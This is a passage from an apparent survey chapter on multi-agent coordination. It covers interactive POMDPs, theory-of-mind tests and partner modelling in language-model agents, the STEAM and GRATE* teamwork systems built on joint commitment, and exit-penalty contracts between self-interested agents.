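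Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (first published in 2005), illustrate this with a game show. A contestant gains 10 if she opens the door with a prize behind it and loses 100 if she opens the door with a tiger behind it. She can also give up 1 to listen for a growl, and she hears it from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. With only one move left, she should open a door only if she is at least 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. After one growl, she is 85 per cent sure, and after a second from the same side, she is about 97 per cent sure.

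Now a second player can open the doors too. An ordinary POMDP can represent this player only as noise, for example as a 10 per cent chance that each door opens on any turn. If the hosts place the tiger at random again whenever a door opens, the contestant is only about 95 per cent sure where the tiger is after the second growl. She also can't learn anything about the other player, because the noise is a fixed part of the framework, so even if he opens a door after every second growl, she will never come to expect it.

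Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP moves the other player out of the noise and into the hidden state. For an agent i with one partner j, the set of interactive states is

IS(i) = S × M(j)

where S is the set of physical states and M(j) is the set of possible models of j. The agent now holds probabilities for combinations, such as "the tiger is on the left, and j believes it is on the right".

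Some of the models of j are simple, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call these subintentional. In one, all of j's actions are equally likely, and in another, j draws its actions from a fixed distribution that i has to learn. An intentional model describes j as a planner that has its own beliefs, available actions, observations and rewards, and chooses rationally given all of these. Goal inference as described above is the special case in which i is unsure only about j's rewards. After each turn, i has to work out what j has probably seen, how that has changed j's beliefs, and which model of j fits best. Because i's actions can change only the physical state, i can influence j's beliefs only through what j observes.

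The partner's beliefs may themselves be about i, including i's beliefs about j, and so on without end. For this reason, it is generally possible to compute only approximate solutions. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, a 2014 paper that builds on the framework, gives the usual way of cutting the nesting off at a fixed level l:

- IS(i, 0) = S
- IS(i, l) = S × M(j, l − 1), for l of 1 or more

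At level 0, the agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats its partner's actions as noise. At level 1, it has beliefs about a partner at level 0, and at level 2 about a partner at level 1. A program can solve these levels from the bottom up, first working out how a level-0 agent would act, then the best response to that, and so on.

The cut-off makes the calculation finite, but it can still be large. Suppose an agent has three partners and considers four possible models of each, which makes 12 models at depth one. Each modelled partner also has three partners, including the original agent, and needs four models of each, so there are 144 models at depth two and 1,728 at depth three. With a single partner, the numbers would be 4, 16 and 64. The agent also has to solve a planning problem for each intentional model before it can use that model to make predictions.

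The cut-off also makes an agent underestimate partners that reason as deeply as it does. An agent at level 2 can represent only partners at level 1 or below, so if two copies of it meet, each mistakes the other for a shallower reasoner.

Game theory offers a way to avoid building the whole tree. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, so agents can look for a stable combination of strategies instead of modelling one another. But many games have several equilibria, as with the two friends who could both go to Bach or both to Stravinsky. An equilibrium also doesn't specify what an agent should do if its partner departs from it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept the extra work of modelling so that their agent can respond to the partner it actually has.

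### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. When applied to a language model, the term describes what the program can do and doesn't imply that the program has a mind. The classic test is a story about a false belief. One character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the test-taker has to say where the absent character will look for it.

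Early results for language models conflicted. *ToMBench* (2024), a set of tests of reasoning about other minds, cites 2023 studies in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did very well on false-belief stories, but raises the worry that models rely on accidental patterns in the text. *FANToM* (2023), an earlier benchmark, cites evidence that the models could not do this kind of reasoning robustly.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most of these benchmarks measure the wrong thing. People who can predict what someone will do normally use the prediction when deciding how to act, but language models may not, so a test of prediction may be less informative about models than about people. They therefore separate literal theory of mind, the ability to predict a partner, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to one. They measure the first by how far the predicted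 actions are from the partner's actual actions, and the second by regret, the reward the best response to the partner would have earned minus the reward the agent earned.

The main experiment is a game of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that makes the same move for 100 rounds. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play averages about 1 point per round less than the best response. Llama-2 70B correctly predicted 96.8 per cent of its partner's moves. If it had played the winning move against each prediction, it would have averaged about 0.05 points per round less than the best response, but it actually averaged 0.97 less. A simple learning program that kept a table of moves and payoffs averaged 0.08 less.

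A newer model, Llama-3 70B, still lost 0.24 points per round even when Riemer and colleagues told it what its partner was about to play. They attribute much of the problem to the difficulty of reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

A model trained to reason at length, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did much better against the same kind of partner, losing only 0.07 points per round even though it predicted only 64 per cent of the moves. It was less reliable against partners that responded to its moves. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, its regret was 4.79 points per round, compared with 0.25 for the table-keeping program, although it did better than that program in a repeated game like the one about the two concerts. All of these models are now old, so their scores are of little use for judging current ones, but they show that a model can predict its partner's moves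 well and adapt to them poorly, or the reverse.

Riemer and colleagues argue that agents dealing with people or imperfect programs should adapt to them instead of aiming for an equilibrium, because guarding against the worst possible partner gives up what the agent could gain with the actual one. No opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy, such as playing each move a third of the time in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Riemer and colleagues accept that agents can rely on such strategies without adapting in closed systems made up entirely of well-designed AI agents. They also accept that prediction is enough if the system only advises a person who makes the decision.

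The benchmark *EnactToM* (2026) is designed to test functional theory of mind in embodied agents. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) discuss the gap between literal and functional theory of mind in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*.

### Acting on the estimate in time

An agent can also fail to use a correct estimate because it is busy with another task. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues compare this to a student who keeps working on an analysis after the professor has changed the project's direction (*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, 2026). They built an agent for a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. A language model chooses the agent's next task, such as chopping or washing up, and a simpler program carries out the individual moves.

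A separate module estimates the partner's current task with the formula given earlier, multiplying the probabilities of the partner's recent moves. Tasks the partner has done most often get a higher prior. The module has no access to the partner's program, so it uses the agent's own, in effect working out what the agent would do if it had each task. This works only as far as the partner behaves like the agent.

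The agent abandons its own task if the partner's moves have become improbable under the current estimate, but only if that estimate was stable and confident and the agent hasn't just replanned, since one odd move may mean nothing. The module checks for a contradiction before it updates the estimate, because updating first might shift the estimate to fit the surprising move and hide the contradiction.

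Goel and colleagues tested the agent with 12 partners that had different preferences and compared it with ProAgent, another agent built on a language model. In the most open kitchen, the two identified the partner's task about equally often, 79 and 78 per cent of the time. But even after identifying it correctly, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable task in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for the new agent. In the kitchen where the players depended on each other most, these error rates were 47 per cent for ProAgent and 42 per cent for the new agent, and all the agents built on language models scored close to zero.

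In the open kitchen, with partners who preferred plating and washing, the agent replanned only after a contradiction, about twice per game, and scored 1,533 points on average. An agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and scored 1,490, and one that replanned after certain events did so 169 times and scored 1,510. Frequent replanning therefore doesn't explain why the agent did better, and replanning only after a contradiction gave about the same result with far less computation. With partners who preferred cooking, however, the agent scored 337, while the one that replanned every ten steps scored 515.

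Rao and Georgeff's rule for a single agent was to reconsider only when something significant has changed. When an agent has a partner, a significant change can happen entirely on the partner's side, while the agent's own task is still possible and going well.

### Keeping several guesses open

Most language-model agents write down what they think their partner is doing. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a poor way to hold an uncertain belief, because a written sentence tends to record only one guess. An agent that has written "he is making soup" may plan as if this were certain, while a Bayesian agent that gives soup a probability of 0.73 still allows for the possibility that he is clearing up.

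Their method replaces the sentence with ten vectors, which are lists of numbers like those a language model computes internally. During training, two copies of the same small model, Qwen3-8B, play together. As one copy writes out its reasoning, the program extracts ten vectors from that copy's internal state. The second copy can't see this reasoning and learns to produce similar vectors from what it can observe. The second copy gets no reward for doing well in the game. Later, with a new partner, it first produces its ten vectors and then reasons and acts with them as part of its input.

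The training raised the average score over three Overcooked kitchens from 94.7 to 106.7. Telling the untrained model to think about its partner gave 96.4, and training it instead to describe the partner's reasoning in words gave 97.6. The gain carried over to GPT-5.4, a partner from another model family, with which the trained agent scored about 17 points more than the untrained one. In a negotiation between several parties with private preferences, the training raised the share of games that ended in a deal from 62 to 71 per cent.

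Sivakumaran and colleagues also asked the agents multiple-choice questions about their partners, with six options each. The trained agent correctly named its partner's current task 62 per cent of the time and the partner's next action 64 per cent of the time, up from 53 and 55 per cent before training. It correctly identified what the partner believed the agent itself was trying to do 52 per cent of the time, up from 42. So the vectors carry information about the partner. The results fit the idea that the vectors represent several guesses at once, but they could also help for some other reason.

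The method needs access to a partner's written reasoning during training, and both copies must start from the same model. Sivakumaran and colleagues also warn against modelling too much of what a partner wants. For example, two chefs in a crowded kitchen each need to know whether the other wants the same pan, but not what the other wants for breakfast tomorrow.

### When more modelling hurts

Deeper reasoning can be harmful even when every step is correct. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road may swerve to the same side if each predicts which way the other will go and responds to that. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with agents that reason to a fixed depth. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings. An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0 and responds to the action it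 predicts. An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1.

In the simplest task, two agents repeatedly choose A or B. Each gets 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, so each can earn at most 75 points over 15 rounds. Suppose both have just chosen A. Two agents of order 0, which do not model their partners, both switch to B and score nothing again. Two agents of order 1 each expect the other to switch, so both stay with A and also score nothing. An agent of order 2 expects its partner to stay, so it switches, as an agent of order 0 would.

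Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times with Llama-3.3-70B, in this game and three others. In the two grid games, the agents had to reach their targets without blocking each other, and in the kitchen they had to deliver a soup. Fewer steps are better, and a failed attempt counts as the maximum number of steps.

| Orders of the two agents | Choosing A or B (points, maximum 75) | Wider grid (steps, maximum 30) | Narrower grid (steps, maximum 30) | Kitchen (steps, maximum 100) |
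|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

Pairs whose orders differed by one did well, and the others mostly failed. Raising both agents from order 0 to order 2 helped little, while raising only one to order 1 solved the problem.

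Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It keeps three imaginary partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and records how often each has correctly predicted the real partner's action. One version always follows the best predictor so far. It scored 70 or 75 points with every partner of a fixed order, but two copies of it playing together scored 0. A second version picks a predictor at random, favoring those that have made fewer mistakes. Two copies of this version scored about 68, because the randomness let them act differently from each other, as the game requires.

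The advantage of matching orders shrinks when there are more ways to succeed. With three options instead of two, and with more random language models, mismatched pairs scored between 40 and 66 points, and one well-matched pair scored only 46. Mu and colleagues changed the number of options and the randomness together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Sivakumaran and colleagues' adaptive method raised the average score only from 94.7 to 98.9 when they tried it with their smaller model in ordinary Overcooked kitchens.

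Modelling other agents can also hurt because the agent does it badly. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026), three agents supplied a simulated city with food, medicine and security. Each district used up 10 units of each resource per turn and lost health when its stocks ran low. Depending on the run, the agents wrote down what they expected the others to do, their own beliefs about the situation, both, or neither. A logic program checked their beliefs about the situation for contradictions.

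The effects differed among the five models, all of which were old by 2026. GPT-4o did well in every version. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with the additions. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it only predicted the others, and got worse when it also had to keep checked beliefs. Weaker models often predicted their partners wrongly and then based their coordination on the mistake. Kostka and Chudziak suggest that the extra reasoning can overload a model. They didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, so their results are better evidence that such additions can fail than evidence about which models they help.

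### How much modelling is enough

The agents in that city had little need to infer goals because they shared one aim, had fixed jobs and told each other their plans. Designers who control the whole team can go further by computing a joint plan centrally and giving each agent its part. Decentralized POMDPs work this way, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi contrast them with their own framework. With a convention such as keeping left, the two drivers don't have to guess. The teamwork program STEAM also tracks only as much about its teammates as coordination requires.

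An agent can sometimes do well even with a stranger without an explicit model of what the stranger wants. The table-keeping program in Riemer and colleagues' experiment learned which move scored best after the previous one. That is feasible with three moves and 100 rounds, but not in a kitchen with thousands of possible situations, where agents can instead get experience in advance. In most of Goel and colleagues' comparisons, two agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful actions, outscored the agents built on language models. When Mu and colleagues paired different types of agent in Overcooked, one trained in a similar way needed 49.1 steps, and the two adaptive agents needed 48.1 and 49.2.

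Knowing the partner's plans still helps. In Sivakumaran and colleagues' kitchens, an untrained agent that received its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, which is 23 points more than it scored without them. The ten vectors recovered about half of that gain. The agent was still wrong about its partner's current task more than a third of the time, but a model has to be accurate only where a mistake would change what the agent does.

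An agent needs to know more about its partner when their interests conflict, because the partner may be pretending. But a better model of someone can also help an agent work against them. In Decrypto, a game in which one player tries to break a code that two others share, the training by Sivakumaran and colleagues raised the code-breaker's win rate from 87.4 to 93.5 per cent. Riemer and colleagues expect people to welcome an agent that adapts to them when they work together, but to want protection from it otherwise.

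## Building a joint commitment into an agent

An agent has to guess less about its partners if they have agreed on what they are doing and tell each other when something changes. In the 1990s, two research projects built this into working programs, each after simpler teams had failed.

One project simulated helicopter pilots for military training. A company of up to eight helicopters flies to a holding point, one or two scouts go ahead to check the battle position, and the others follow when the scouts report back. Tambe's *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* (1996) describes a first version in which each pilot had about 1,000 rules, including hand-written plans for coordinating with the others. During an exercise in October 1995, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. On another occasion, the commander recognised that the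 mission was over and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position. The programmers could add a rule for each such failure, but the next one was very hard to foresee.

The other project managed an electricity network in a scenario based on a real system in northern Spain. Jennings (1992), in *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, reports similar trouble with his first framework, GRATE. Agents kept working on goals that another agent already knew to be obsolete. They dropped requests without telling whoever had made them, and waited for the results of tasks that others had abandoned. Both projects then turned to the theory of joint commitment.

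### Team operators and the team state

Tambe's solution was STEAM ("a Shell for Teamwork"), which *Towards Flexible Teamwork* presented in 1997. It extends Soar, a system for programming single agents with rules. A Soar agent acts through operators, which are much like the plans of other single agents. Each operator has rules for when to select it, how to carry it out and when to stop. A broad operator, such as carrying out a mission, leads to narrower ones, such as flying a route or hiding behind a ridge.

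In the first version, every operator described what one pilot was doing. Such operators were poorly suited to activities that no single pilot performs, such as waiting while scouts check the battle position, when some pilots fly ahead and others stay behind. STEAM therefore adds team operators, which describe what a team or part of a team is doing. When an agent selects an operator, the program labels it with the agent or team that will carry it out. If the label is a team, its members must form a joint commitment. If it is only the agent, the operator works as it did before. Because the program sets the label at run time, the same operator can serve teams of different sizes.

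The result is a hierarchy of commitments. The company is jointly committed to the mission and, as part of that, to engaging the enemy. Within the engagement, each pilot individually intends to use its own weapons. As in SharedPlans, the others need to know that a subteam intends to do its step, but not how.

The second addition is the team state. A Soar agent already has a private state, which holds its own information. The team state holds what the agent thinks the team mutually believes, such as who the members are, who leads them and where they are to land. STEAM uses it as a practical substitute for the endless levels of mutual belief. The agents have no shared memory, so each keeps its own copy. To keep the copies consistent, STEAM lets only a team's own team operators change that team's state. A pilot that spots a tank can record it in its private state at once, but can't add it to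 the team state on its own.

A difference between the two states can prompt a message. Suppose the company is flying home and one pilot sees enemy tanks on the route. This meets one of the conditions for ending the team operator "fly the flight plan", but the fact is not yet in the team state. The pilot therefore adopts the goal of telling the team. Its message names the sender, ends the flight plan and calls on the company to evade a tank. Only then does the operator end, so the pilot doesn't swerve away alone. (STEAM can also leave out a message when sending it would cost more than it is likely to save.)

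The message also includes the tank's position and direction. The theory of joint commitment requires the pilot only to make it known that the flight plan has failed, but the others can't evade a tank without knowing where it is. The designer therefore declares what information the next operator needs, and STEAM adds it to the message.

STEAM follows a version of the theory that also covers a case missing from the 1990 definition of the weak goal. An agent that privately discovers that the reason for a goal no longer holds must make this known, just as it must if the goal has been achieved or is impossible. Jennings had already described the weak goal this way in his account of Cohen and Levesque's work.

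### Forming the commitment

A lone agent can adopt an intention in one step. In STEAM, a team forms a joint commitment to an operator by request and confirmation:

1. The leader broadcasts a request to take on the operator, and adopts a weak goal for it.
2. The other members wait for the request. Then, one after another, each broadcasts a confirmation and adopts the same weak goal.
3. Once every member has confirmed, the joint commitment is in force and the team starts to act.

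The weak goals bind the members before a joint commitment exists. If a leader that has sent its request, or a member that has confirmed, finds that the task is impossible, it must tell the others, even if some of them have not yet replied. The exchange also prevents another failure of the first version, in which one pilot processed its orders before the others and flew off while they were still at base. An earlier form of STEAM lacked this exchange, and its agents sometimes wrongly assumed that a joint commitment existed.

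If the commitment has not formed within a time limit, the leader repeats the request. In the first version, two companies accidentally used the same radio channels, and the interference blocked a commander's opening message, so his company waited forever. Repetition handles that case but does not solve the coordinated attack problem, and Tambe leaves unreliable communication to later work.

In the theoretical protocol that Tambe takes from Smith and Cohen, each member may confirm or refuse, and a single refusal prevents the joint commitment. In the STEAM program, subordinates have no veto. A subordinate that initially disagrees still conforms to the leader's choice, so its confirmation shows that it received the request and is ready to start.

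### Noticing that a role has failed

Under the definition of a joint commitment, members may stop when they mutually believe that the goal is impossible, but the definition does not specify whether losing one helicopter makes it impossible. Tambe points out that a company of eight helicopters should not give up its mission just because one is shot down. In his version, the loss of a member ends the joint commitment only if that member's role was critical or if a rule set in advance requires it.

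To judge this, an agent needs to know how the team's task depends on its members' roles, meaning the activities that each member or subteam carries out for the team. The designer can specify three relations:

- **AND:** the team succeeds only if every role is carried out.
- **OR:** the team succeeds if at least one role is carried out.
- **Dependency:** one member can carry out its role only if another carries out its own.

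The designer can also combine AND and OR requirements. If a task requires (A or B) and C, the team can continue after losing either A or B, but losing C makes the task unachievable. A dependency can make one member of an OR group indispensable too. A formation of helicopters can continue without most of its members, for example, but all the others depend on the one in front. If it crashes, the others cannot carry out their roles until one of them takes the lead.

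An agent may learn that a role has failed by seeing a helicopter go down or by receiving a message about a change of roles. STEAM also treats a role as failed if nobody has been assigned to it, or if no member of the responsible subteam can do its part.

When an agent infers that a team operator has become unachievable, STEAM starts another team operator called "repair". The whole team is then jointly committed to the repair, and its members must tell each other if the repair succeeds, fails or becomes unnecessary. If the cause is a critical role, they look for a substitute in four steps:

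1. Each member compares the requirements of the role with its own abilities and those of the others, leaving out whoever caused the failure.
2. It rules out candidates whose existing commitments are critical, for instance because they already have a role in an AND group or because all the others depend on them.
3. A remaining candidate takes the role, and the team hears about the change.
4. The substitute drops its old role and any commitments that conflict with the new one.

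Suppose the company's orders fail to name any scouts. In the first version, the pilots flew to the holding point and waited for a report that nobody was going to make. In STEAM, waiting there is a team operator with an AND relation between the scouts and the others. The pilots find that nobody has the role of scout and infer that the operator is unachievable, so the company starts a repair. The leader of a subteam that can scout works out that the subteam can take on the role without abandoning a critical commitment, and announces this to the company. The subteam's members delete their conflicting commitments, and the company then carries out the original operator with the new scouts.

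Some failures have no such remedy, and Tambe reports that the scout's crash was one of them. The company then starts a team operator called "complete failure", which in this setting means returning to base. Because this is also a team operator, a pilot cannot decide alone that the mission is over and leave the others behind.

### How much of it carried over

Tambe used STEAM's teamwork rules in two helicopter missions, Attack (described above) and Transport, where escort helicopters protect others carrying troops. The rules aren't specific to helicopters, so he could also use them in RoboCup, a simulated soccer tournament.

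| Domain | Agents per team | All rules per agent | Teamwork rules | Reuse of teamwork rules | Team operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2–8 | 1,575 | 283 | First use | 17 |
| Transport | 3–16 | 1,333 | 283 | 100% | 14 |
| RoboCup | 11 | 454 | 110 | 38% | 11 |

Transport needed no new rules for coordination or communication. But both helicopter domains ran in the same simulator, so soccer was the harder test. Tambe attributes the lower figure there to the players' weak spatial reasoning and poor tracking of other players. They often did not recognise what the opposing team was doing, or even that a teammate's pass had failed. These weaknesses made it harder to reuse the rules for monitoring roles, repairing failures and detecting threats. A general model of teamwork therefore still depends on each agent's domain-specific abilities.

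Tambe also estimates that without the rules, the 17 team operators in Attack would have needed 51 separate operators, three each to request, confirm and end a commitment, not counting special cases. The rules also made changes easier. When military experts wanted the company to avoid enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, the programmers only had to write the manoeuvre and add one condition for ending the flight plan, because the existing rules already covered informing the team.

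The evidence that STEAM improved performance is less exact. Tambe lists nine failures of the first version and explains how STEAM deals with each. In test runs of Attack, almost all the earlier teamwork failures disappeared. STEAM's pilots also took part in about ten military exercises and received favourable reviews from expert pilots. However, Tambe gives no failure rates for the two versions, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

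### Commitment to a plan as well as a goal

Jennings had changed the theory itself five years earlier, arguing that a joint goal is not enough for joint action. A government and its national bank may both want to reduce inflation together, and know this about each other, but they won't act jointly if they can't agree on a plan. His theory, joint responsibility, adds a second commitment, to a common plan. The partners don't have to work out the plan before they start, but they must agree that they need one and that they will follow it.

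Jennings also requires every member to contribute something. If two people lift a table while a third lies on a beach, unaware of them, he does not count the third as part of the team, partly because each additional member adds to the work of coordination.

Having two commitments lets an agent respond differently to different problems. In the electricity network, one agent monitors the network, another diagnoses faults and a third identifies the area of the blackout. Jennings considers five ways in which their joint work can go wrong:

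| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The reason for the goal disappears | The fault was only temporary |
| The goal becomes unattainable | Too much data is missing for a diagnosis |
| The plan becomes invalid | The network has changed, so the diagnosis rests on an outdated model |
| The plan becomes unattainable | The monitor loses its supply of data |
| An agent violates the plan | A more urgent task delays the work on the blackout area |

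In the first two cases, the agents should give up the goal. In the other three, they may be able to keep the goal and change the plan or its timing. In every case, the agent that discovers the problem must tell the others about it and give the reason.

*Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993) separates a commitment, which is a pledge to take a certain course of action, from a convention, which specifies when to reconsider the commitment and what to do then. Jennings rewrites Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal as a commitment with a convention, so that its three grounds for dropping a goal become occasions for the agent to consider dropping its commitment.

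Cohen and Levesque build these conditions into the definition of commitment. Jennings objects that this makes it impossible to model an agent that pursues a goal until it succeeds, even after concluding that it never will. If the conditions are in a separate convention, a designer can change them without changing what commitment means. Jennings also proposes that all coordination mechanisms reduce to commitments and conventions.

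### The electricity experiments

Jennings built joint responsibility into GRATE\*, a new version of his framework. One agent acts as organiser and sets up the joint work in two phases. It first asks agents that might be able to help whether they will take part, then settles who will do what and when, one task at a time. For example, if the organiser asks the blackout agent to start at time 19 and that agent is busy, it can suggest time 22. When two tasks clash, agents give priority to the more important one.

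Jennings compared three versions of the team in a simulation of fault diagnosis. The first followed joint responsibility. The second, which he calls implicit, had no joint plan, and agents passed on only results they knew would interest the others. The third, which he calls selfish, set up joint work in the same way as the first, but an agent that discovered a problem stopped its own part without telling the others. The first and third versions differed mainly in whether agents reported problems.

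The joint work took 68 processing cycles if nothing went wrong. Jennings measured wasted effort as the number of cycles an agent kept working after an event made the work pointless. He varied the chance of a problem from 0 to 100 per cent, spread the causes and times of the problems evenly, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. The team with joint responsibility wasted the least effort, followed by the implicit team and then the selfish one. The gap grew as problems became more common.

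The individual cases help explain this. The monitor needed seven cycles to check the network, so it could take that long to notice that a fault was temporary. Under joint responsibility, the other agents stopped one message later, while in the selfish team they kept working until they finished their tasks. The implicit team did as well as the responsible one here because the monitor already had the diagnosing agent and the blackout agent on its list of agents to send network news.

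But when the diagnosing agent found that too much data was missing, it had no result to pass on. The monitor in the implicit team would have continued forever if Jennings hadn't set a cut-off of 80 cycles. That team's average waste therefore depends partly on the cut-off he chose.

In a further experiment, Jennings gave the agents extra tasks that interrupted the joint work. Agents with joint responsibility told each other about delays and used the time for other tasks. Agents in the implicit team waited for results without knowing that the results would be late.

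Joint responsibility delayed the start of work. When messages took one cycle to arrive, the responsible team began work at cycle 19, while the first agent in the implicit team began at cycle 7. When messages took 15 cycles, the responsible team began at cycle 131, and the first agent in the implicit team still began at cycle 7. The measure of wasted effort doesn't include this delay, because it covers only what happens after a problem arises. Jennings attributes the delay to the protocol, which assembled each team and plan from scratch, and thinks designers could shorten it by settling more in advance. He accepts that the overhead may be too high for joint work that rarely runs into difficulty.

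He had also expected joint responsibility to need much more computation, but it made little difference as long as each agent could apply at least five coordination rules per cycle. With fewer, the responsible team was slower than the implicit one. All these results come from one scenario with three agents, so they are better evidence for the pattern than for its size in other settings.

### A layer on top or changes inside

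GRATE\* adds teamwork as a layer above the programs that do the work, such as diagnosing faults. The layer controls when those programs start, pause or stop. COLLAGEN, a system by Rich and Sidner based on SharedPlans, goes further and treats the underlying agent as a black box while managing its collaboration with a human user.

A layer lets designers keep programs that already work. Designers also reused the original GRATE's general rules, without adding to them, to diagnose faults in a particle accelerator and to manage overloads in a telephone network. Tambe counts reuse across domains as an advantage of STEAM over GRATE\*, but designers had already done something similar with GRATE\*'s predecessor.

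The drawback is that a layer may receive too little information about what happens below it. In Jennings's experiments, the diagnosing agent recognised that it lacked data only when its current task ended, even if the data had been missing near the beginning. A program that could inspect the steps within the task might warn its partners sooner.

STEAM extends the agent's architecture, Soar, to represent a team's activities. It adds team operators, team states and a restriction on who may change them. Tambe agrees with Grosz that designers can't simply patch teamwork onto a finished agent. However, he keeps the rules for forming commitments, monitoring roles and making repairs in a separate module, because building them permanently into the architecture could make agents too rigid.

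Tambe thinks the choice should depend on how closely the agents work together. If they have many nested goals that keep changing, he favours changes inside the agent. He also criticises joint responsibility because it appears to allow only two levels of joint commitment, one to a goal and one to a plan, whereas STEAM can add further levels as the work unfolds. His argument is based on design, and he did not test it by building the same team both ways.

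### When members disagree

Neither system helps much when agents want different things. STEAM has no procedure for negotiation and relies on the leader to settle disagreements, especially about what to do next. This suits a military company with one mission, but it doesn't explain why a subordinate should accept a choice it has good reason to reject. Agents in GRATE\* can decline to take part or suggest another time for a task, but Jennings lists negotiation over the group and its plan among the features still missing.

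*The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1999) describes cooperation without assuming that agents are disposed to help. An agent first recognises that others could help with one of its goals, then seeks partners. The group tries to agree on a plan, and its members carry out the roles they have negotiated. Since agents join only if they choose to, the process can fail before any joint work starts. It can also fail later, for instance if the group discovers that the assumptions behind its choices were false.

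This gives agents a say that STEAM's subordinates lack, but it is a specification in logic, which a computer can't run directly. Wooldridge and Jennings intend programmers to derive data structures and algorithms from it. They chose logic over game theory partly because game theory assigns each agent a numerical payoff for every outcome, which they consider impractical for many real problems.

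## When to leave a commitment and when to say so

An agent can drop a joint goal only after it notices a reason to, and looking for reasons takes time. Levesque and colleagues specify which beliefs allow an agent to stop, but not how often it should reconsider.

### Reconsidering often or rarely

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this question in a single agent. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear. The agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and the grid keeps changing while the agent plans. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

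Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones spent their time confirming plans that were still good. But when it changed quickly, the cautious agents noticed sooner that a hole had gone or a better one had appeared, so they did better. The right level of commitment therefore depends on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes.

Ideally, an agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its plan, but it can't know this without reconsidering. Designers therefore rely on signals that take little computation to check. Goel and colleagues' kitchen agent, for example, replanned only after its partner's moves contradicted its estimate. Philosophers still work on the underlying question, which Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* treats as one of finding principles for when an agent ought to undo an intention.

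A lone agent that gives up one hole for a nearer one wastes only its own steps. When an agent has a partner, part of the loss falls on the partner. If Kate drops the dinner for a better invitation, Dan may already have made the lasagna. A rule that counts only Kate's gains and losses lets her leave too easily. The joint persistent goal makes it too hard for agents with separate interests to leave, because it doesn't count a better offer as grounds for leaving.

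### Paying to leave

Suppose agent A has promised to do a job for agent B and then gets a better offer elsewhere. If A leaves, it gains 6 and B loses 9, so together they lose 3. A would stay if the two were a team with a single shared payoff, but it leaves if it cares only about its own.

A contract can charge A for leaving. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, analyse contracts that either party can leave at any time, without giving a reason, by paying the other a penalty that they agreed in advance. They had first proposed such contracts in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*. In the example, different penalties have these effects:

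| Penalty | A's gain if it leaves | B's gain if A leaves | Total | Does A leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −9 | −3 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | −5 | −3 | Yes |
| 9 | −3 | 0 | −3 | No |

The penalty only moves money from A to B, so it can change A's decision but not the total. With a penalty of 4, A still gains by leaving, so it leaves even though the exit is harmful overall, while a penalty of 9 is enough to make A stay.

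Any penalty above 6 would prevent this exit, but 9 has the advantage of equaling B's loss. If A later got an offer worth 12, it would pay the 9 and leave, B would be no worse off, and the two together would gain 3. A penalty of 15 would prevent that exit too. But B's loss may depend on events nobody can foresee when the parties sign, so a fixed penalty will sometimes permit a harmful exit or prevent a useful one.

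Cooperative agents can manage without penalties. In the contract net, an early protocol for sharing out tasks, an agent could cancel a task it had given to another agent, even after the other had done part of it. Sandholm and Lesser point out that this worked because the agents were not self-interested, so the one that lost its work did not need compensation.

Self-interested agents could instead write a contract that lists every event that would change their obligations. Sandholm and Lesser object that the parties may not know all the possible events, that the combinations of events soon become too numerous to list, and that some events are visible to only one party, which may lie about them. A joint commitment has a similar weakness because it lets an agent stop when it believes the goal is impossible, and only that agent can inspect its beliefs. An exit penalty removes the need to verify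 either events or beliefs.

The option to leave can even make a deal possible. In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, a contractor needs a job done and a contractee can do it, but each may later get a better offer from someone else. The contractor's best outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so it would pay 50 on average by waiting. The contractee's best outside offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110, so it would earn 55 on average by waiting. No binding contract suits both, because the contractee wants at least 55 and the contractor will pay at most 50.

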